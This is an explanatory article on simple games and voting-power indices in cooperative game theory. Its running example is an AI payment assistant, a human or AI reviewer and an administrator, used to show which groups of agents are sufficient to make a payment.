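# Which groups of AI systems or people can bring about an outcome: simple games and related models

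## The question and the basic model

A simple game is a mathematical model of which groups can bring about a stated outcome. It takes a fixed set of agents, which may be people, companies, states or AI systems, and gives every possible group of them the value 1 if the group can bring the outcome about and 0 if it cannot. "Simple" refers to these two values. *Simple Games*, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1954), describes games in which each group "either wins outright or is completely impotent". The model belongs to cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve by acting together, and its best-known use is the analysis of voting bodies.

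### A payment with three agents

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant handle its bills. The assistant can request a payment but cannot release money. A reviewer, who may be a person or a second AI system, can approve a request but cannot start one. An administrator holds full credentials for the account and can pay alone. The outcome is that the company pays a particular invoice today. The three agents form 2³ = 8 groups, counting the empty group and the group of all three.

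| Group | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | no one acts |
| assistant | 0 | a request without approval |
| reviewer | 0 | nothing to approve |
| administrator | 1 | pays alone |
| assistant, reviewer | 1 | request and approval |
| assistant, administrator | 1 | the administrator pays |
| reviewer, administrator | 1 | the administrator pays |
| all three | 1 | either route works |

An *outcome* is an event stated precisely enough that it either happens or does not. "The company manages its bills well" is too vague. A *coalition* is any set of agents considered together, whether or not they have agreed to cooperate, so the value 1 for the assistant and the reviewer does not mean that they are planning anything. The *characteristic function*, written v, assigns each coalition its value. Here v({administrator}) = 1 and v({assistant}) = 0. A *simple game* consists of the set of agents,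 usually written N, and the function v, which is normally also assumed to be monotonic, as explained below.

A coalition with value 1 is *sufficient*, meaning it can bring about the outcome without help from the other agents in N. Writers on voting call such a coalition "winning" and the others "losing". The bank's computers must also work for the payment to go through, but they count as background and are not in N. If a clerk at the bank could hold up the payment, the clerk would belong in N, and the table would grow to sixteen rows.

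Five of the eight coalitions are sufficient, but three of those five would still be sufficient without one of their members. A *minimal sufficient coalition* is one that stops being sufficient if any member leaves. The two minimal sufficient coalitions here are {administrator} and {assistant, reviewer}.

### Monotonicity and the short list

No coalition in the table loses its 1 when somebody joins it. This property is *monotonicity*. Formally, for any coalitions S and T:

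if S ⊆ T, then v(S) ≤ v(T),

where S ⊆ T means that every member of S also belongs to T. Since the only values are 0 and 1, the condition excludes just one pattern, a sufficient coalition inside an insufficient one. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, point out that the same condition can run downwards: every part of an insufficient coalition is insufficient too.

Besides monotonicity, many authors require that the empty coalition have value 0 and the coalition of everyone value 1. Simple games are then the monotone Boolean functions (rules that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1, and whose result never falls when an input rises), excluding the two constant functions, as *On Dedekind's problem for complete simple games* (2010) notes. With three agents, fixing those two values leaves six free entries and so 2⁶ = 64 possible tables, of which only 18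 are monotone.

Monotonicity lets the two minimal sufficient coalitions stand for the whole payment table, because a coalition is then sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient one. Even without monotonicity, every sufficient coalition contains a minimal one. If a sufficient coalition is not minimal, it contains a smaller sufficient coalition, which is either minimal or contains a still smaller one. The number of agents is finite, so this sequence must end, and it ends at a minimal sufficient coalition. The converse, that every coalition containing a minimal sufficient one is itself sufficient, follows directly from monotonicity.

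The step fails if, for example, joining a coalition means logging in to the account, and the bank locks the account whenever the administrator and the assistant are logged in together. The entries for {assistant, administrator} and the coalition of all three then drop to 0. The smallest sufficient coalitions are still {administrator} and {assistant, reviewer}, so anyone who rebuilt the table from that list would get those two entries wrong.

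When the property holds, the list of minimal coalitions can be much shorter than the full list of values. In a game that Valentiner and Volić describe, with four players p₁ to p₄, the minimal coalitions {p₁, p₂} and {p₂, p₃, p₄} determine all sixteen values, five of which are 1. In another four-player game, from the lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games*, four of the eight winning coalitions are minimal. The list can still be long, however. In a committee of ten where any six can pass a motion, 386 of the 1,024 coalitions are sufficient and 210 of those are minimal. One can also list the maximal insufficient coalitions, which in the payment case are {assistant} and {reviewer}. The lecture slides *Simple Games* (2026) give four lists that each determine a monotone game: all the winning coalitions, all the losing ones, the minimal winning ones and the maximal losing ones.

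*A Special Class of TU games* justifies monotonicity for votes on the grounds that "more supporters should not harm the coalition". For payments, the natural argument is that a superfluous member can stand aside. For example, the administrator's credentials work just as well when the assistant sits idle in the same coalition. This argument holds only if newcomers can stand aside and their mere presence changes nothing.

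In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) had to add monotonicity to their model as an explicit assumption. Several of their examples concern firms that poison a river, and one clause of the model excludes a firm that dumps a toxin and its antidote at the same time, because an added action could then undo the harm done by the others. An assistant that cannot help flooding the reviewer with requests until the valid one gets lost would similarly undo what the other agents had achieved. Whether monotonicity holds therefore depends on how agents affect one another, and it may be false for any particular group.

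### Another outcome, another game

A simple game describes a set of agents relative to one outcome. Replace "the company pays this invoice today" with "nobody pays this invoice today", and suppose that each agent can work towards this only by withholding its own part. A coalition can then prevent payment exactly when the agents outside it cannot pay. In symbols, with v* for the new values and N∖S for everyone outside S:

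v*(S) = 1 exactly when v(N∖S) = 0.

The administrator, who can make the payment alone, cannot stop it alone, because the assistant and the reviewer can still make it together. The assistant and the reviewer cannot stop it together either, because the administrator can still pay. Three coalitions can stop it: {assistant, administrator}, {reviewer, administrator} and all three agents. The first two are minimal. Voting theorists study these as blocking coalitions, in what they call the dual game. Valentiner and Volić mention the American jury as a case where the game depends on whether 1 stands for a guilty verdict or an innocent one. If a conviction needs every juror's vote, any single juror can prevent it.

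This changes if the administrator can also freeze the account. It is then doubtful whether the assistant and the reviewer "can" pay, because the administrator, who is outside their coalition, can prevent payment alone. Giving their coalition a value of 1 was justified only while the administrator's choices were to pay or do nothing. Later models deal with this by counting only outcomes that a coalition can guarantee whatever the others do.

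Small differences in how the outcome is worded can also change which groups suffice. The payments company Stripe offers a digital wallet, Link, that AI agents can use. In Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent creates a request to spend a specific amount at a specific seller, the customer approves it, and Link returns a payment credential that works once. If the outcome is "the agent completes a purchase with a Link credential", the agent and the customer suffice together, but neither suffices alone. If the outcome is "the seller receives the customer's money", the customer suffices alone, because the customer still has an ordinary bank card.

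Whether an agent is sufficient by itself also depends on its permissions. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the customer must review every request, but the company plans to let people choose when agents may act without further approval. For purchases that need no further approval, the agent would be sufficient by itself, even if its software and skill had not changed. A table of 1s and 0s therefore describes agents under particular rules at a particular time.

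### Could, would and did

A value of 1 means that a coalition *could* bring the outcome about. A table of coalitions doesn't show whether it *would* do so or whether it *did*.

"Could" can refer to a general ability or a specific one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) contrasts two equally trained tennis players, one at the service line with racquet and ball and the other miles from any court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability to serve now. Similarly, an administrator on a long flight without internet access has the general ability to pay invoices but lacks the specific ability to pay a particular invoice today. For an outcome with a deadline, v should record the specific ability.

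Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in one sense, but had no control over the result. An assistant that might guess the administrator's password on the first attempt is able to pay only in that sense, so it gets a 0 in the table.

Philosophers have often tried to define ability by a conditional: an agent can do something if and only if the agent would do it if the agent tried. Applied to a coalition, v(S) = 1 would mean that the outcome would follow if all the members of S tried together. This analysis has many critics, but it works tolerably well for payments, and it shows why a coalition might not bring about an outcome that it could, because its members may never try. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) uses the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the legal power that marriage gave him over his wife. Mill still had that power, because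 the outcomes would have come about if he had favoured them. Likewise, an administrator who has sworn never to touch the account still has the value 1.

Researchers who test AI systems distinguish *capability* from *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The two need different mathematics because more capability never lowers the chance of success in the standard statistical model, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though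 both may be able to calculate the averages.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured such tendencies with questions easy enough that ability would not limit the score. They used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion. Estimates of these tendencies from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This is fairly direct evidence that what a system can do and what it would do need to be measured separately.

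The measuring scales are still coarse. Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities. To check their questions, they asked a second language model to judge which range of a tendency each question was built to pick out, without showing it the answer. Its judgment matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%, on a seven-level scale. So in the payment case, a reviewer that approves everything and one that approves nothing have the same row in the table if they hold the same permissions.

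Whether a group *did* bring about the outcome depends on what actually happened. If the administrator paid the invoice, the assistant and the reviewer did not bring about the payment, although they could have. Cases are harder when more agents act than the outcome requires. Braham and van Hees imagine three walkers who lift a fallen tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No single walker's effort was sufficient, and none was necessary, since the other two would have managed. But it would be absurd to conclude that nobody rescued the jogger. Braham and van Hees therefore count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that actually occurred and were together sufficient. Each walker's effort was a necessary part of two sufficient pairs, so each walker contributed to the rescue.

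By the same test, a person can take part and contribute nothing. Braham and van Hees describe a committee whose five members hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal. The first three vote in favour. The first two have enough votes without the third, with 55 together, while the first and third have only 50 and the second and third only 35. The third member's vote is therefore never a necessary part of a sufficient set. If the fourth member had also voted in favour, the third member's vote would have been necessary to one such set, because the first, third and fourth members hold 65 votes together but only 50 without the third.

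The difference between "could" and "would" also affects monotonicity. If the administrator can pay an invoice alone, then the administrator and the assistant can pay it together, as long as the assistant can stand aside. The same does not hold for "would", because an administrator who always pays promptly when working alone may leave an invoice unpaid on the assumption that the assistant has dealt with it.

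## Voting committees as lists of winning coalitions, from 1944

A table of 1s and 0s needs the least interpretation when it describes a committee vote. The coalition is the set of members who vote yes, the outcome is the motion passing, and the committee's rules fix every entry in advance. Voting yes takes no special skill, so there is little doubt about what a group "can" do.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced simple games in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, reissued 2007). Much of the book concerns games in which coalitions can secure varying amounts of money, but the tenth chapter covers games in which each coalition either wins or loses. They start with the full list of winning coalitions, reduce it to the shorter list of minimal ones, and then work through the possible games for small numbers of players.

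Von Neumann and Morgenstern also wanted to know how the winners would share the prize. In their three-person majority game, any two players can join forces to take a prize of 1. *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957) discusses one solution, a set of three divisions: (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). No pair of players would both gain by switching from one of these divisions to another, but from any other division, some pair would both gain by switching to one of these three. For example, players 1 and 3 would both prefer (½, 0, ½) to (0, ¾, ¼).

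Larger games proved much harder. Luce and Raiffa reported an overwhelming variety of solutions in the games already studied, and nobody yet knew whether every game had a solution. But they also noted that the list of winning coalitions completely characterises a simple game. Theorists could therefore study the list without first settling who gets what.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined simple games more narrowly than is usual today. In their games, one side won what the other lost, so whenever the players split into two sides, exactly one side was winning. Valentiner and Volić trace the broader definition to Shapley, who wrote his 1954 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and published the work in a journal in 1962. In the journal version, he sketched applications to the United States Congress and the United Nations Security Council.

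Shapley's memorandum included a table of all simple games with four or fewer players. Such a table is practical only for a few players. If games that differ only in the players' names count as one, there are 8 monotone games with three players, 28 with four, 208 with five and 16,351 with six.

### Dictators, vetoes and dummies

A *dummy* is a member who can leave any winning coalition without making it lose. In a monotone game, the dummies are the members who belong to no minimal winning coalition.

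A *veto player* belongs to every winning coalition. The five permanent members of the Security Council are the standard example. A substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. (In practice a permanent member can abstain without stopping a resolution, which a model with only "in" and "out" cannot record.)

Writers define *dictator* differently. *A Special Class of TU games* applies the word to anyone who can win alone, so one game can have several dictators. Valentiner and Volić call such a member a "passer" and reserve "dictator" for a member whose presence is both necessary and sufficient to win, which makes everyone else a dummy. In the payment case, the administrator is a passer but not a dictator in this stricter sense, because the assistant and the reviewer can pay without the administrator. Payments could therefore continue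 if the administrator's account were suspended, whereas suspending the account of a dictator in the stricter sense would stop them all.

A division of the prize that no coalition can improve on exists only if some member has a veto, and it gives everything to the veto players. If a division gives something to a member without a veto, the other members can win without that member and share the whole prize, so they can all do better by rejecting the division. The three-person majority game has no veto player, so some pair can always improve on the proposed division.

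### Proper and strong games

A game is *proper* if every two winning coalitions have at least one member in common. Valentiner and Volić instead require that a coalition and its complement (everyone outside it) never both win. The two conditions are equivalent for monotone games. If S and T both win and have no member in common, then T lies inside the complement of S, so by monotonicity the complement of S also wins.

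A game is *strong* if, whenever a coalition loses, its complement wins. A four-member committee that needs three votes to pass a motion is not strong, because if it splits into two pairs, neither pair can pass anything.

A game that is both proper and strong always has exactly one winning side, as von Neumann and Morgenstern required. Some writers, including Isbell, Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou, whose results appear below, call a game "strong" only if it has both properties.

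Both properties are desirable in an election between two candidates. If the rule were not proper, both candidates might have the support of a winning coalition, and if it were not strong, possibly neither would have it. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, give the example of seven professors choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Bob. The two full professors have 4 votes each, the two associate professors 2 each and the three assistant professors 1 each, and a candidate needs 8 of the 15 votes. There are fifteen minimal winning coalitions, but the panel can find the winner without searching through them. It can ask the two full professors first, then the two associate professors, then two of the assistant professors, stopping as soon as a pair agrees. If every pair is split, the last assistant professor decides.

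Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou also restate a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin, which assumes that every voter prefers one of the two candidates. Under this assumption, a rule treats the candidates alike and never rewards a voter for misreporting a preference if and only if its winning coalitions form a monotone game that is proper and strong.

A voting rule that isn't monotonic can reward dishonest voting. If an additional supporter could turn Ann's victory into a defeat, that supporter would do better by voting for Bob. This is a firmer reason for monotonicity than the intuition that extra support should do no harm, but it applies only when there is a rule to choose. A committee can choose how it counts votes, whereas a company that puts several AI agents to work on one account has to find out whether they get in each other's way.

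Properness suits votes because motions can conflict. If two groups with no members in common could each pass motions, one might adopt a budget while the other rejected it. The majority games that Luce and Raiffa describe prevent this by requiring more than half of the players. The case for properness is weaker when the results cannot conflict. For example, a committee might let any three of its ten members put an item on the agenda, and it does no harm if two separate trios ask for the same item.

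Capabilities often resemble the agenda example. The administrator can pay the invoice, and so can the assistant and the reviewer together. These two coalitions have no member in common, so the payment game is not proper, but two separate groups can both be able to do the same thing without contradiction. A second way to pay can reduce delays, but the company also has to guard it against fraud.

### Blocking coalitions and the dual game

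It would be contradictory if a coalition could bring about an outcome that everyone else could prevent. We can check that this never happens by using the dual game, in which v*(S) = 1 exactly when v(N∖S) = 0.

*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) calls a coalition S *blocking* under the same condition, v(N∖S) = 0, so the winning coalitions of the dual game are the blocking coalitions of the original game. Valentiner and Volić state this result too, but their definition of "blocking" also requires the coalition itself to be losing, which makes the result false. In the three-person majority game, two members can win and the remaining member alone cannot. The pair therefore wins in the dual game, but it is not blocking under the narrower definition because it also wins in the original game.

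A coalition S is blocking exactly when it includes at least one member of every minimal winning coalition, because the agents outside S then do not contain any minimal winning coalition in full. In the payment case, as before, the blocking coalitions are those that contain the administrator and at least one of the other two.

Taking the dual twice restores the original game, because v**(S) = 1 exactly when v*(N∖S) = 0, and therefore exactly when v(S) = 1. If S is winning, then, the agents outside S are not blocking. This holds even in games that are not proper, so a model of capabilities does not need to be proper to avoid contradiction. The argument still assumes that outsiders can prevent the outcome only by withholding their own part, so it does not cover an administrator who can freeze the account.

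The dual gives another way to describe properness and strength. In a proper game, the complement of a winning coalition loses, so every winning coalition is blocking. In a strong game, a coalition wins if its complement loses, so every blocking coalition is winning. A game with both properties is its own dual. The following table applies this to all eight monotone games with three agents.

| Minimal winning coalitions | In words | Proper | Strong | Minimal winning coalitions of the dual |
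|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 is a dictator | yes | yes | {1} |
| {1,2} | 1 and 2 must agree | yes | no | {1}, {2} |
| {1,2,3} | all must agree | yes | no | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| {1,2}, {1,3} | 1 and one other | yes | no | {1}, {2,3} |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | any two | yes | yes | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| {1}, {2} | either 1 or 2 | no | yes | {1,2} |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | anyone | no | yes | {1,2,3} |
| {1}, {2,3} | 1, or the other two | no | yes | {1,2}, {1,3} |

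The last row is the payment game, with the administrator as agent 1. Every game in the table is proper or strong, but with four agents a game can be neither. In an example from Valentiner and Volić, a coalition wins if it contains at least one of agents 1 and 2 and at least one of agents 3 and 4. Then {1,3} and {2,4} both win, while {1,2} and {3,4} both lose. A contract that needs a signature from either of two lawyers and from either of two accountants works this way.

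Valentiner and Volić would call the contract game a *product* of two smaller games, because a coalition must win in both. A legislature whose two chambers must both approve a bill is also a product. In a *sum* of two games, winning in either is enough, as with the two routes to payment. Duality swaps sums and products, because stopping a bill that needs both chambers takes a block in only one, while stopping something that either of two groups can do takes a block on both. The contract's minimal blocking coalitions are therefore the two lawyers together and the two accountants together.

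### Weighted games

Many voting bodies give their members different numbers of votes. In a *weighted game*, each agent i has a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and a coalition wins exactly when its members' weights add up to at least a quota q. Such a game is usually written [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. Examples include the International Monetary Fund and parliaments in which each party votes as a block. The payment game is also weighted, with weight 2 for the administrator, weight 1 each for the assistant and the reviewer, and a quota of 2.

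A list of weights can be much shorter than a list of winning coalitions. Leaving abstentions aside, the Security Council's rule can be written as a weight of 7 for each of the five permanent members, a weight of 1 for each of the other ten members, and a quota of 39. The five permanent members and four others total exactly 39. If one permanent member is missing, the other fourteen members total only 38.

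Every weighted game is monotone, because no weight is negative and so adding a member never lowers a coalition's total. A weighted game is also proper if its quota is more than half of the total weight, because two disjoint winning coalitions would together need more than the total weight.

A member's voting weight may not reflect their power. *A Special Class of TU games* gives two examples. In [51; 49, 49, 2], any two members win and no one wins alone, so the member with 2 votes has as much power as each member with 49. In [10; 7, 4, 3, 3, 1], the member with 1 vote is a dummy, and the member with 4 votes has no more power than either member with 3. Such cases are one reason measures of voting power start from coalitions rather than weights.

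### The trading argument

Some simple games cannot be represented by weights. Suppose a company can pay an invoice from either of two bank accounts. Agents 1 and 2 are the assistant and the reviewer for one account, and agents 3 and 4 have the same roles for the other. The minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {3,4}. Mixed pairs lose. For example, {1,3} has two assistants and nobody to approve a request.

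If weights and a quota q existed, {1,2} and {3,4} would each weigh at least q, so their total weight would be at least 2q. Swapping agents 2 and 3 gives {1,3} and {2,4}, which both lose, so their total weight would be less than 2q. But both pairs of coalitions contain the same four agents, so the two totals would have to be equal, and therefore no such weights and quota exist.

Weights put agents in a single order, in which an agent with more weight is at least as useful as an agent with less, whoever the partners are. In the two-account game, agent 1 is a more useful partner than agent 3 for agent 2, but a less useful one for agent 4, so no weights can represent the game. In *Simple Games versus Weighted Voting Games*, Hof, Kern and colleagues call a game "complete" if its agents can be put in such an order. Every weighted game is complete, but some complete games have no weights.

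The mathematicians Alan Taylor and William Zwicker turned the swap into a general test. A trade starts from a list of winning coalitions, possibly with repeats, and moves members among them so that each agent ends up in as many coalitions as before. A game is *trade robust* if no trade can make every coalition on the list lose. Taylor and Zwicker proved that a simple game is weighted if and only if it is trade robust, a result Taylor (1995) also discusses.

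One direction repeats the argument about the two accounts. If k winning coalitions weigh at least kq in total, a trade leaves that total unchanged, so they cannot all become losing coalitions. For the other direction, treat the weights and the quota as unknowns. Each winning coalition's total must be at least q, and each losing coalition's total must be less than q. If these inequalities have no solution, then by a standard theorem on linear inequalities, some of them can be added together, with repeats if needed, to give a contradiction. The unknowns cancel in this sum only if it contains as many winning as losing coalitions and each agent appears equally often in both. The winning coalitions can therefore be rearranged into the losing ones, which is a trade.

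Engineers reached an equivalent condition while studying switching circuits. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz explain in *Characterization Threshold Functions* that weighted games correspond to threshold functions, which switch on when a weighted sum of inputs is high enough. Much of the deep work on these functions dates from the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the mathematician John Isbell had anticipated some of it while studying simple games.

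Swapping members between two coalitions is enough to show that the two-account game is not weighted, but some larger games require trades among more coalitions. For some games, the smallest trade that works involves about half as many coalitions as there are agents.

Every monotone game with up to three agents has weights, and 25 of the 28 games with four agents do. The exceptions are the two-account game, its dual (the contract game) and a chain whose minimal winning coalitions are {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. Among games that are both proper and strong, the smallest without weights have six agents. Isbell (1959), in *On the Enumeration of Majority Games*, cites a complete list of 30 such games with up to six agents, of which 21 have weights.

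Luce and Raiffa mention another family of simple games, which comes from finite projective geometry. In the game from the smallest projective plane, seven players form seven minimal winning coalitions of three, and every two players share exactly one of these coalitions. With the players suitably numbered, the coalitions are 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. This game is also proper and strong, but exchanging players 3 and 4 between 123 and 145 produces 124 and 135, which both lose.

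Real institutions can also have voting rules that no set of weights can represent. Valentiner and Volić cite the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution. Its general formula requires approval by the federal Parliament and by at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half of the population of all the provinces. Suppose that two coalitions of seven provinces both qualify, and that one gives Ontario, the most populous province, to the other in exchange for two small provinces. The coalition without Ontario may then fall short on population, while the other has only six provinces.

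Some voting rules cannot be expressed with one set of weights but can be expressed with several, if a coalition must meet the quota for each set. The European Union, for example, requires the support of 55% of its member states, including at least fifteen of them, and these must also represent 65% of its population. Hof and colleagues call the smallest number of weighted games needed to represent a game in this way its *dimension*. The two-account game has dimension 2. A coalition wins it exactly when it wins both [2; 0, 2, 1, 1] and [2; 2, 0, 1, 1]. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} score 2 in each and win, while each mixed pair scores only 1 in one of them and loses.

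Hof and colleagues also study how far a game is from having weights. In one example, eight agents form a ring, and a coalition wins if it contains two neighbours and otherwise loses. If every neighbouring pair must weigh at least 1, the whole ring must weigh at least 4, because it divides into four separate pairs. Taking every second agent divides the ring instead into two groups of four, at least one of which must weigh 2 or more. Both groups lose because neither contains neighbours. Any assignment of weights therefore gives some losing coalition at least twice the weight required of a winning pair. For a ring of n agents, where n is even, the corresponding figure is n/4. They proved that the figure is at most 2n/7 for every simple game with n agents, and confirmed the conjectured limit of n/4 for some classes of games.

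### Simple games without monotonicity

Some authors leave monotonicity out of the definition. *Computability of simple games* (2011) treats any collection of coalitions as a simple game and lists monotonicity, properness and strength as properties that a game may have. With four named agents, and with the values of the empty coalition and the full group fixed, this definition allows 16,384 games, of which only 166 are monotone.

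This freedom is useful for modelling agents that interfere with one another, but several familiar results no longer hold. In the earlier example, where the bank locks the account whenever the administrator and the assistant are logged in together, the winning coalitions are {administrator}, {assistant, reviewer} and {reviewer, administrator}. The minimal winning coalitions no longer determine the rest of the table.

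*A Special Class of TU games* gives two tests for whether a player has a veto. The first is whether everyone else together loses, and the second is whether the player belongs to every winning coalition. The tests are equivalent if the game is monotonic, but can give different results otherwise. In the locked-account case, the reviewer passes the first test because the administrator and the assistant together lock the account, but fails the second because the administrator can pay alone.

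Blocking becomes unreliable for the same reason. The reviewer alone is a blocking coalition, because the assistant and the administrator cannot pay together. If the assistant joins the reviewer, they no longer block, because the administrator can pay alone. A company that knew only that the reviewer could block payment would be wrong to infer that the reviewer and the assistant could block it together.

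The weighted model still fails if negative weights are allowed. A negative weight could represent an agent who hinders every coalition it joins, but the assistant helps the reviewer and hinders the administrator. Moving the assistant from {assistant, reviewer} to {administrator} turns two winning coalitions into two losing ones, {reviewer} and {assistant, administrator}. The total weight of the two coalitions stays the same, so no single weight for the assistant, positive or negative, can describe both effects.

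## How much each member counts, from 1954

Voting weights can be a poor guide to power, so a *power index* instead gives each agent a number that summarises how often a coalition is sufficient only because that agent belongs to it.

Such numbers have had legal uses. Some local legislatures in the United States gave representatives votes in proportion to their district's population. Suppose four representatives have 30, 30, 30 and 10 votes, and a motion needs 51. Any two of the first three can pass it, and the fourth never makes a difference. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, reports that courts had generally found such arrangements unconstitutional but accepted legislatures in which each member's measured power roughly matched the district's population, though there was more than one way to measure power.

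### Three indices

Two small games show how the indices work. In both, A is an administrator, B an assistant and C a reviewer, and the outcome is that an invoice is paid. In G1, A can pay only together with B or C, so the minimal sufficient coalitions are {A,B} and {A,C}. G2 is the payment game from the earlier sections, whose minimal sufficient coalitions are {A} and {B,C}. Each game is the dual of the other.

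Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed the first index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They wanted to predict the effects of redesigning a legislature, since a voting rule can favour some members without its designers noticing. If agents join a coalition one at a time, the agent who makes the coalition sufficient by joining is *pivotal*. An agent's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible joining orders in which that agent is pivotal. *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988) quotes the original explanation, in which the order represents enthusiasm for a bill and the keenest supporters declare themselves first.

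| Order of joining | Pivotal in G1 | Pivotal in G2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A |
| A, C, B | C | A |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | A | C |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | A | B |

In both games A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the index is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). For larger games it is easier to add up coalitions than orders. If agent i joins just after the members of S, those members can have arrived in |S|! orders and the remaining agents can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, which gives

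SSᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. In a monotone game the last bracket is 1 if i turns S from insufficient to sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

The *Banzhaf index* drops the order of joining. It is the share of the other agents' coalitions that agent i turns from insufficient to sufficient:

Bzᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

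This amounts to assuming that each of the other agents tosses a fair coin to decide whether to join. The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965, but *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) also credits Lionel Penrose, who wrote about it in 1946. In both games, A makes three of the four possible coalitions of the other agents sufficient. In G1 these are {B}, {C} and {B,C}, but not the empty coalition. In G2 they are the empty coalition, {B} and {C}, while {B,C} is already sufficient without A. B makes a difference only to {A} in G1 and only to {C} in G2, and C's position mirrors B's. The Banzhaf index is therefore (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) in both games. These numbers add up to more than 1, and many writers rescale them, here to (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

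The two assumptions can give very different results in larger groups. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, every coalition size is equally likely, whereas the coin tosses behind the Banzhaf index mostly produce coalitions of about half the agents. In a committee of ten that can act only unanimously, each member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/10 and a Banzhaf index of 1/512.

John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed a third index in 1978. The *Deegan–Packel index* assumes that only minimal sufficient coalitions form, that each is equally likely, and that its members share the credit equally. With M for the set of minimal sufficient coalitions and |M| for their number,

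DPᵢ = (1/|M|) × Σ 1/|S|,

where the sum runs over the coalitions S in M that contain i. Membership of a large coalition therefore counts for less than membership of a small one, as *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) points out. In G1, A has half of the credit in each of the two minimal coalitions. In G2, A has all of the credit in one and none in the other. Either way A averages 1/2, and B and C get 1/4 each.

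### What the number hides

None of these indices shows whether A can act alone. A thief with A's credentials could pay an invoice in G2 but not in G1, and suspending A's account would stop all payments in G1 but not in G2.

Kaniovski and Kurz (2015), in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, list the Shapley–Shubik and rescaled Banzhaf indices for all weighted games with up to three voters, and the rows for G1 and G2 are identical. For these two indices, the same is true of every game and its dual. Take a coalition S without agent i, and let R be everyone else apart from i. By the definition of the dual game,

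v*(R) = 1 − v(S ∪ {i}) and v*(R ∪ {i}) = 1 − v(S).

So i turns S from insufficient to sufficient in the original game exactly when i turns R from insufficient to sufficient in the dual. Each S has its own R, so the Banzhaf counts are equal. The Shapley–Shubik indices are also equal, because reversing the order of joining puts the members of R before i instead of the members of S. In the table, for example, B is pivotal for the order A, B, C in G1 and for C, B, A in G2. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, calls this property self-duality, meaning that an agent's power is the same whether measured by winning or blocking coalitions.

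The Deegan–Packel index gives agents the same values in a game and its dual for every monotone game with three agents, but not always with four. In the game with minimal coalitions {p₁, p₂} and {p₂, p₃, p₄}, p₁ gets 1/4 and p₂ gets 5/12. The dual has minimal coalitions {p₂}, {p₁, p₃} and {p₁, p₄}, and p₁ and p₂ each get 1/3. Only p₂ can act alone in the dual, but its value falls to equal p₁'s, so the change makes the index no better for identifying agents who can act alone.

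Two indices from the sociologist James Coleman do distinguish the cases. *Measuring influence in command games* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2009) gives formulas for both. Each starts from the number of coalitions that an agent makes sufficient, which is three for A in both G1 and G2. Coleman's index of the power to prevent action divides this number by the number of sufficient coalitions, and his index of the power to initiate action divides it by the number of insufficient ones. G1 has three sufficient coalitions and five insufficient ones, so A scores 1 for preventing and 3/5 for initiating. In G2, A scores 3/5 for preventing and 1 for initiating. An agent that scores 1 for preventing has a veto, and an agent that scores 1 for initiating can bring about the outcome alone.

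### The dispute over the right index

Theorists have tried to choose between indices by listing properties, or axioms, that an index ought to satisfy. This has not ended the argument, because the Shapley–Shubik index follows from one set of axioms and the Banzhaf index from another, as *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* recounts.

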